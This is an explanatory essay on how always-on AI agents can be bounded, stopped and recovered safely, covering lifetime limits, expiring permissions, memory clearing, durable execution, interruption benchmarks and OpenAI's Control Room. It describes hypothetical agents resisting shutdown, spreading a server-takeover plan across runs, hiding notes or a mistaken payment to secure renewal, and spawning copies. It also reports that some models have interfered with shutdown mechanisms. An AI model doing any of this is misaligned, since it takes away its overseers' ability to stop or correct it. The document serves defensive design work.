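The surrounding software has five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a durable list of events, usually a database table, and a separate program called a worker takes events from it. Without the inbox, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

The same robustness makes the agent harder to stop for good. If the manager kills the invoice agent halfway through a run, the remaining events are still in the inbox, and the worker starts a new run when it reads the next one. She would have to halt the worker as well. *Long-running agents*, a guide from Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, calls them "durable identities, not always-on processes". On Cloudflare's system, an agent's saved data and schedules survive a restart, but the variables in its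 working memory do not. Anthropic stores the full record of a session outside the text that the model can currently see, so the model can resume from where it last stopped reading. Ending a run therefore doesn't delete the agent's plan or cancel its next scheduled task.

Anthropic attributes the recent spread of these agents to falling costs and to models that are better at checking in with the user at the right time. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with a 40% saving on typical work. The cost of long work is falling faster than the cost of short work, which gives companies another reason to let agents keep running.

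### Short runs, long objectives

If each run lasts at most τ minutes, then N runs last at most Nτ minutes in total, which is unbounded unless N is bounded. Suppose the invoice agent wakes every half hour, day and night, and works for ten minutes each time. Over a 90-day quarter, it completes 4,320 runs and 720 hours of work without any run exceeding its time limit.

The agent's objective determines whether it has a reason to protect its later runs. If the objective covers only the current run, spending two minutes resisting shutdown is worthwhile only when the probability of an early shutdown is above 20%, as with any ten-minute timer. If the objective is the number of invoices matched in the quarter, the agent has 43,200 minutes of work to lose at the start, and the threshold falls to about 0.005%.

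An agent can also spread a long plan over many runs. Suppose it needs 24 hours of work to gain control of the company's servers. That is 144 ten-minute runs, which take three days at 48 runs a day, provided the agent's notes carry the plan from each run to the next.

It might seem easy to confine the objective to one run, but the notes get in the way. They help only later runs, so an agent that counted nothing beyond the current run would have no reason to spend time on them. The company has to reward good notes somehow, and its method sets the planning horizon:

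- An overseer can score the notes when the agent writes them, as in MONA, so that no later result affects the reward.
- The score for a run can include the invoices matched in the next run. The objective then covers two runs.
- The score for a run can include a share of the next run's whole score.

The last method has a much longer reach than it appears to. If r_k is the number of invoices matched in run k and w is the share, the score S_k is

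S_k = r_k + wS_(k+1) = r_k + wr_(k+1) + w²r_(k+2) + …

This is the usual discounted return, with runs in place of steps. If w is 0.9 and all runs are equally productive, the later runs together count nine times as much as the current one, although none of them lasts longer than ten minutes.

In the wholesale simulation by Bansal and colleagues, only notes and records linked one day to the next. Rewarding their model for the quarter's final profit still made it protect its customers more reliably, which is some evidence that learning can extend across separate runs. Most leading models did badly without such training, so saved notes alone were not enough for competent long-term planning across a series of runs.

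### What a guarantee of halting makes possible

Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, gives a different reason to limit an agent's whole lifetime. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever halt. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

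*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. For any program P and input x, one can write a second program that first simulates P on x and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when P halts on x, so a checker that could recognize every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper concludes that no containment procedure can work for every possible AI.

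Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs. A designer can instead build a system from parts with proven properties, and can choose parts that always halt. If a program always halts and takes inputs of L bits, a checker can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and use a "judge" function to test whether each output is acceptable. A computer could therefore determine, in principle, whether the program ever produces an unacceptable output. Many neural networks are programs of this kind, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers and then stop.

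In practice, there are usually too many possible inputs to test. A 40-bit input has about a trillion possible values, which a computer could test in under two weeks at a million a second. But a 20-character supplier name takes 160 bits at 8 bits per character, which gives about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values. Testing them all would take more than 10^31 years, even at a billion a second. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prefer a filter, which runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The filter needs one check per output, but it slows the system down and can make it less accurate. It also needs a judge, and they regard writing one as the main difficulty.

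A language model writes until it produces a token that marks the end of its text. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so developers cap the number of tokens to make each call to the model halt. But an agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, and this loop may continue forever even if every call halts. Similarly, a judge that approves answers one at a time does not assess their combined effect.

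Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The final state can be a group of states that the agent never leaves, as long as the group is small enough for experts to examine each state (they suggest about 2^5, or 32). They also describe an objective that works like a shutdown timer.

The always-on design runs the agent inside another loop. If the step counter returns to zero whenever the agent wakes, every run halts, but the series of runs may go on forever. To make the whole agent halt, the designer has to keep the count from one run to the next and store it where the agent can't change it. The limit also has to be low enough to be useful. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable number, but a computer that takes a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to count that far.

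An agent that never halts can sometimes still be checked. Suppose we prove that any run starting from an acceptable saved state does no harm and leaves an acceptable saved state. Then, if the first state is acceptable, every run is safe. Engineers use this method, called proof by inductive invariant, for software that is meant to run indefinitely. A short limit on each run helps because the proof has to cover only one run at a time.

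The proof rules out only what its definition counts as harm. If the agent raises a supplier's credit limit by 1% in each run and the judge accepts any change that small, the limit doubles after 70 runs, or in about a day and a half. The definition has to cover changes that accumulate across runs as well as the effects of a single run.

So some safety proofs don't need a bound on the agent's lifetime, and having one isn't enough to make a proof feasible. Melo and colleagues note that a guarantee of halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned with what people want, but doesn't make the system aligned. The efficient randomized check that Nayebi describes covers a fixed number of steps, so an operator who extends an agent's life would have to repeat it.

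### Large projects from bounded services

Parts that halt are easier to check, so a designer might try to carry out large projects using only such parts. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services instead of a single agent with lasting goals. Each service would perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources, then deliver its result. Some services can develop new ones, so the system can gain abilities without any part that pursues aims of its own. People would still choose the long-term aims.

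In the company's accounts department, one service could read the amounts on an invoice, another could look for the matching payment, and a third could draft a letter to the supplier for the clerk to approve. The company could test each service separately on cases with known answers. It could also give the same job to two independently built services and compare their results. Drexler thought developers could prevent services from colluding by making them different from one another and limiting the information they share.

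This works best for tasks that METR would count as short. In the debugging example, a person or a coordinating program has to remember what earlier fixes revealed and choose the next step. If a person does this, the work can go no faster than that person. If a program does it using a stored record, the program and the services together form an always-on agent.

The usual reply to Drexler is that such an assembly may pursue long-term aims even if none of its parts does, and it may not need a coordinator with a goal. Suppose the company tries several versions of each service every quarter and keeps the combination that earned the most. This selects for effects that take a quarter to appear, including some that nobody would approve, such as letters that discourage suppliers from disputing an underpayment. Farquhar and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem in their loan experiment,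 where the hack returned once approval depended on results, even though training was still myopic. Services may also advance longer-term aims by trading with long-lived agents, or with one another in a chain.

The reply shows that a system made of bounded services may not itself be bounded, but it doesn't make Drexler's design pointless. Each time one service passes its work to another, people can read the work, test it or replace the service. They lose those opportunities if they automate the handovers and the choice of what to do next. Persistent mode automates that choice, since Codex would set its own follow-up tasks. Drexler argued that people would not need unified agents to get highly capable AI. He may be right about that but wrong about what companies prefer to build.

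### Limits that span runs

To bound an always-on agent as a whole, a company needs limits that persist when the agent sleeps. The simplest is a total lifetime, such as 30 days or 1,000 runs, after which the worker program stops waking the agent. This is the counter that Melo and colleagues propose, applied to runs. The limit has to cover copies and successors, because otherwise an agent with access to a cloud account could restart the count by launching a new copy. The argument for a lifetime limit is theoretical, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether one changes how an always-on agent behaves.

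Permissions can expire as well. The company could give the agent payment-system credentials that stop working every Friday unless somebody issues new ones. Web services already use access tokens that expire, often within hours, so the mechanism is familiar and reliable. Nobody needs to find every copy of the agent, because a forgotten copy loses its access too. But expiry doesn't cancel payments the agent has already scheduled. It also fails if the agent can create a new account with lasting access while its own credentials are still valid, so the company should not let the agent grant permissions.

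Clearing the agent's memory limits how far a plan can extend, but it also makes the agent less capable. The supplier table gives a rough measure of the loss. The agent matches one invoice a minute without the table and 1.25 with it, and building the table takes 20 minutes. Suppose the agent works eight hours a night, the company clears the agent's memory at fixed intervals, and the agent builds a new table whenever that is worthwhile.

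| Working time between clearings | Invoices per night | Loss compared with permanent memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 480 | 20% |
| 2 hours | 500 | 17% |
| 1 night | 575 | 4% |
| 1 week | 596 | 0.6% |
| Never | 600 in the long run | none |

In this example, the company loses almost nothing by clearing the memory once a week, because the agent needs much less than a week to rebuild what it lost. The loss would be larger for an agent that keeps learning for months. The company could also have a person check the supplier table and carry it over while deleting everything else.

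An agent's plan may survive the deletion of its notes, however, because the agent can leave itself information in a comment in the ledger, a calendar entry or an email to its own address. On systems that keep a session log, the company has to clear that log too. The wholesale simulation is only indirect evidence about cleared memory, because Bansal and colleagues let the model keep its notes. Comparing agents with and without their notes would show how much long-range behaviour depends on the notes.

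Finally, the company can require a person to renew the agent each week. If nobody does, the agent stops, so it can't keep running unnoticed because a manager is inattentive. Agents with more dangerous permissions can have shorter renewal intervals. OpenAI's instructions for Persistent mode require a person's approval for certain actions, but the agent doesn't need approval to keep running.

An agent can't change when a fixed shutdown timer runs out, but renewal lets the agent influence that deadline. An agent whose objective includes next week's invoices gains from being renewed, and might hide a mistaken payment until the manager has decided whether to renew the agent. To remove that incentive, the designer has to end the objective at the renewal date and never reward an action in training for what happens after that date. Training the agent to be neutral about how long it runs might also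 help, but that training would have to vary the agent's whole lifetime, and DReST has so far varied only the length of single runs.

Renewal also takes up the manager's time. An agent that wakes every half hour completes 336 runs a week, and reviewing each for one minute would take her more than five and a half hours. She is more likely to read a summary, and if the agent writes it, she is relying on the agent's own account of its work to decide whether it should continue.

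## What does it take to stop an agent halfway through its work?

A weekly renewal requirement stops an agent between runs, when it has no unfinished work. But a manager who sees an invoice agent paying the wrong supplier has to stop it mid-run. Stopping an interruptible algorithm early only lowers the quality of its answer, while stopping an agent can also leave changes to bank accounts, databases and other people's inboxes half made.

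### Half-finished work

Suppose the agent is moving the company's supplier records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. The old database worked before the move, and the new one will work afterwards. But if the agent stops halfway, each database holds only half the records, and any program that reads only one of them misses the rest.

A payment can go wrong in the same way. The agent might handle each one in four steps:

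1. mark the invoice as paid in the ledger,
2. send the payment order to the bank,
3. record the bank's confirmation, and
4. email the supplier.

If the agent is stopped between steps 1 and 2, the ledger shows a payment that was never made, so nobody follows up on it. If it is stopped between steps 2 and 3, the money has been sent but the company has no confirmation, so the clerk may pay again.

Databases offer a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect either together or not at all. If a debit and its matching credit are in one transaction, stopping the agent can't leave one recorded without the other. But a transaction in the company's database can't include the bank or the supplier's inbox, so work that involves those systems needs other methods.

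### Saving progress

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes durable execution, a way for agents to recover from crashes. The system that runs the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the recorded results to rebuild its state instead of repeating those steps.

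Prakash's example is an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. In that time its process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. Because the order is in the record, the agent doesn't place it again if the process restarts in the third week.

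The same record is useful when somebody stops an agent on purpose, because it shows which steps are complete. A checklist for developers, *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026), recommends saving the agent's state after each observation and before each change to an outside system. It also recommends rechecking the outside world before acting if time has passed. If the manager stops the invoice agent at two and restarts it at nine, the clerk may have paid some invoices by hand in between.

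### Steps that are safe to repeat

Stopping an agent after it acts but before it records the result leaves a gap in its record. For example, if the stop comes just after the bank makes a payment, the record shows no payment, so a restarted agent pays again. Recording the payment first creates the opposite error, because a stop between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened.

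Engineers close this gap by making the request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. AgentWiki, an online reference on AI agents, describes the usual method, which is to attach a unique identifier called an idempotency key to each request. A bank that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of paying again. The agent can then safely repeat any request whose outcome it doesn't know.

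Language models make this harder. *Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that an agent that restarts from the first step plans its work again and may issue the same refund or charge twice. The new plan may also differ from the first. If the software makes the key from the exact wording of the request, a small change produces a new key and the bank pays twice. A key made from the invoice number avoids this.

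Keys can also expire. The payment company Stripe may delete one after 24 hours, so an agent that stops on Friday and restarts on Monday should first check whether the payment already exists.

### Undoing finished steps

If a job can't continue, the company may want to reverse the steps already taken. AgentWiki describes the saga pattern, in which the system automatically runs a compensating action for each completed step when a job fails partway. The invoice agent's compensating actions might be as follows.

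| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the invoice as paid | Mark it as unpaid | Reports that someone produced in between |
| Send the payment | Ask the supplier to return it | A supplier who refuses |
| Email the supplier | Send a correction | A supplier who has already acted on the first email |

Undoing work takes further actions after the order to stop. If the manager stopped the agent because she no longer trusts it, she shouldn't let it do its own repairs. A separate program can read the log and run the compensating actions, which lets her cut off the agent's access immediately.

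The company could also offer two kinds of stop, one that takes effect immediately and one that lets the agent finish the current invoice. If each of the four payment steps takes five seconds, the second kind can take up to 20 seconds. That delay is fine when the agent is working properly and the manager only wants to install an update, but she needs the immediate stop if the next step is the payment she wants to prevent.

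### Approval before irreversible steps

When an action can't be undone, the agent can prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't act, so this check works even when the manager is asleep. Durable execution makes the wait practical by saving the agent's progress, so it can pause for hours or days and then resume.

Approving actions takes time, and people who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading them. Approval therefore works best when few actions need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that use its Claude models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An agent that pays suppliers would probably take irreversible actions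 much more often.

### Recovery that restarts stopped work

An always-on agent's event inbox can start a new run after someone kills the last one. Many job queues also redeliver the killed job because they treat a deliberate stop as a crash. *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution*, from Restate, which sells recovery software, sets the goal of detecting failures immediately and restarting the work within milliseconds. If the manager kills the invoice agent's process on a system like this, the agent may start paying the wrong supplier again before she finishes checking that it stopped.

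To keep a stopped agent from restarting, the system has to save the stop as the job's final outcome, in the same lasting record as the rest of the work, and check for it before starting anything. Restate distinguishes errors that justify another attempt from terminal errors, and a person's order to stop should be treated as terminal. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, but if the limit is three, an agent stopped on its first attempt can still restart twice.

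### Changing the task halfway

Users often want to correct an agent and let it continue. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests this with 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including a map, a shop and a discussion forum. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an incomplete or incorrect request and a later message that completed or corrected it. The agent received this message 60% of the way through its original series of actions, and everything it had already done was left in place.

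The message could add a requirement, revise a mistaken one or retract one. The table gives the results for additions. The comparison runs never received the message, but Zou and colleagues judged them against the same final request.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Average change in actions | Average change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | −1.0 | +138 |
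| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +0.8 | +671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 0.0 | +1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +0.2 | +186 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +0.4 | +38 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8% | 22% | −0.5 | +89 |

Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message, so more time helped little. Revisions mattered most, because agents that were never told about the mistake almost always failed. Retractions mattered least and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

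The agents used most of the extra tokens on tasks that they failed with or without the message. Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens on these tasks. With an addition, each model also failed one to five tasks that it had otherwise completed. Sonnet had four such tasks and took an average of 22 extra actions on them.

In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum. To succeed, the agent has to change the starting point in the map's "From" field and recalculate. It can fail by acknowledging the message but leaving the old starting point in the field, then reporting times for the wrong route. An agent that changes its plan also has to correct what it has already entered or sent.

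Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions remain difficult for strong models. The results in the table don't establish how much of the difficulty comes from the interruption, because none of the comparison runs had the full request from the start, and some tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption. The six models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also includes no instruction to stop, so it measures how well agents change course, not what state they would leave behind if stopped.

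### How often people step in

Anthropic's study also measured how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. It timed each turn from when the agent began working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

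Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

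Some of the rise may have a simpler cause, which is that users who switch approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action without interrupting the agent. The Decoder, a news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Turns also differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about five for users whom a model rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by as much, experienced users would interrupt less per action, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions compared with 1 for new users. The comparison is rough because one study measures experience by the number of sessions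 and the other by skill at the task.

Users mostly interrupted for ordinary reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude assigned these categories. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

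These figures show that many users are still watching, but not whether they catch the actions that matter. Measuring that would require a count of the harmful actions nobody interrupted. The figures also come from interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. An agent that works overnight has no such user, and Anthropic notes that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

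### Stopping from outside

Interruptibility is the principle that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop or reverse an agent at any point. Some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so a stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Singapore's guidance recommends running the kill switch on a system that the agent can't tamper with. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and can override or reverse their output.

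OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places such controls alongside sandboxes (closed-off environments where the models run), alignment tests and monitoring.

The mechanism depends on the fact that an agent has to call its model again for every new decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

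1. A monitoring model examines the agent's reasoning and actions, and sends the job's identifier to Control Room if the job should stop.
2. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If somebody has stopped the job, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. An agent therefore can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in Control Room also halts every job it covers, at whatever point each has reached. That is tolerable for research, but a company that ran its payments this way would need agents that could all stop safely at any moment.

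If the invoice agent has already started a script that sends 500 emails, refusing the model's output won't stop the script, because it no longer needs the model. The company also has to end such scripts and withdraw the agent's credentials. Any helper the agent launches needs to carry the original job's identifier, so that one command can stop the whole job. If the agent has handed work to another company's agent, the manager can only ask that company to cancel it.

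OpenAI's technical guide *Misalignment monitoring* gives similar warnings to outside developers who use its models. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. An alert that OpenAI has paused a request means only that OpenAI has registered a block. It doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. The guide tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

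### How much happens before the stop

Suppose the invoice agent takes one action every five seconds and the clerk reviews its work every 30 minutes. Up to 360 actions go unchecked between reviews. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment, the agent takes another 180 actions on average before the clerk sees it. If the clerk spends ten seconds checking each action, reviewing all 360 takes an hour, twice as long as the agent took to do them.

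More generally, the number of actions between a mistake and the stop is at most

n × (T_notice + T_decide + T_stop) / s,

where n is the number of agents working in parallel, s is the time each takes per action, and the three T's are the longest times needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave targets for some of these times. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false; otherwise, they were expected to pause the work. The table combines these targets with Control Room's 35 seconds, for agents that take one action every five seconds.

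| How the stop happens | Longest delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects the problem and stops the job automatically | 35 seconds after detection | 7 | 70 |
| A person reviews the work every 30 minutes and stops the job immediately | 30 minutes 35 seconds | 367 | 3,670 |
| An alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30 | 60 minutes 35 seconds after detection | 727 | 7,270 |

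Nearly all the delay in the last two rows comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so an instant halt would prevent only seven actions per agent. Automatic stops are much faster, but a monitor's false alarms will also interrupt good work, which is another reason to make every stop safe.

If 0.8% of the agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate, about six of the 727 actions could not be undone. Requiring approval for those six would protect against them no matter how late the stop came. The company could also make the agent pause after every 50 actions until someone has checked them. Unlike a review every 30 minutes, this limit doesn't allow more unchecked actions when the company switches to a faster model. The company would still need to limit the size of each payment.
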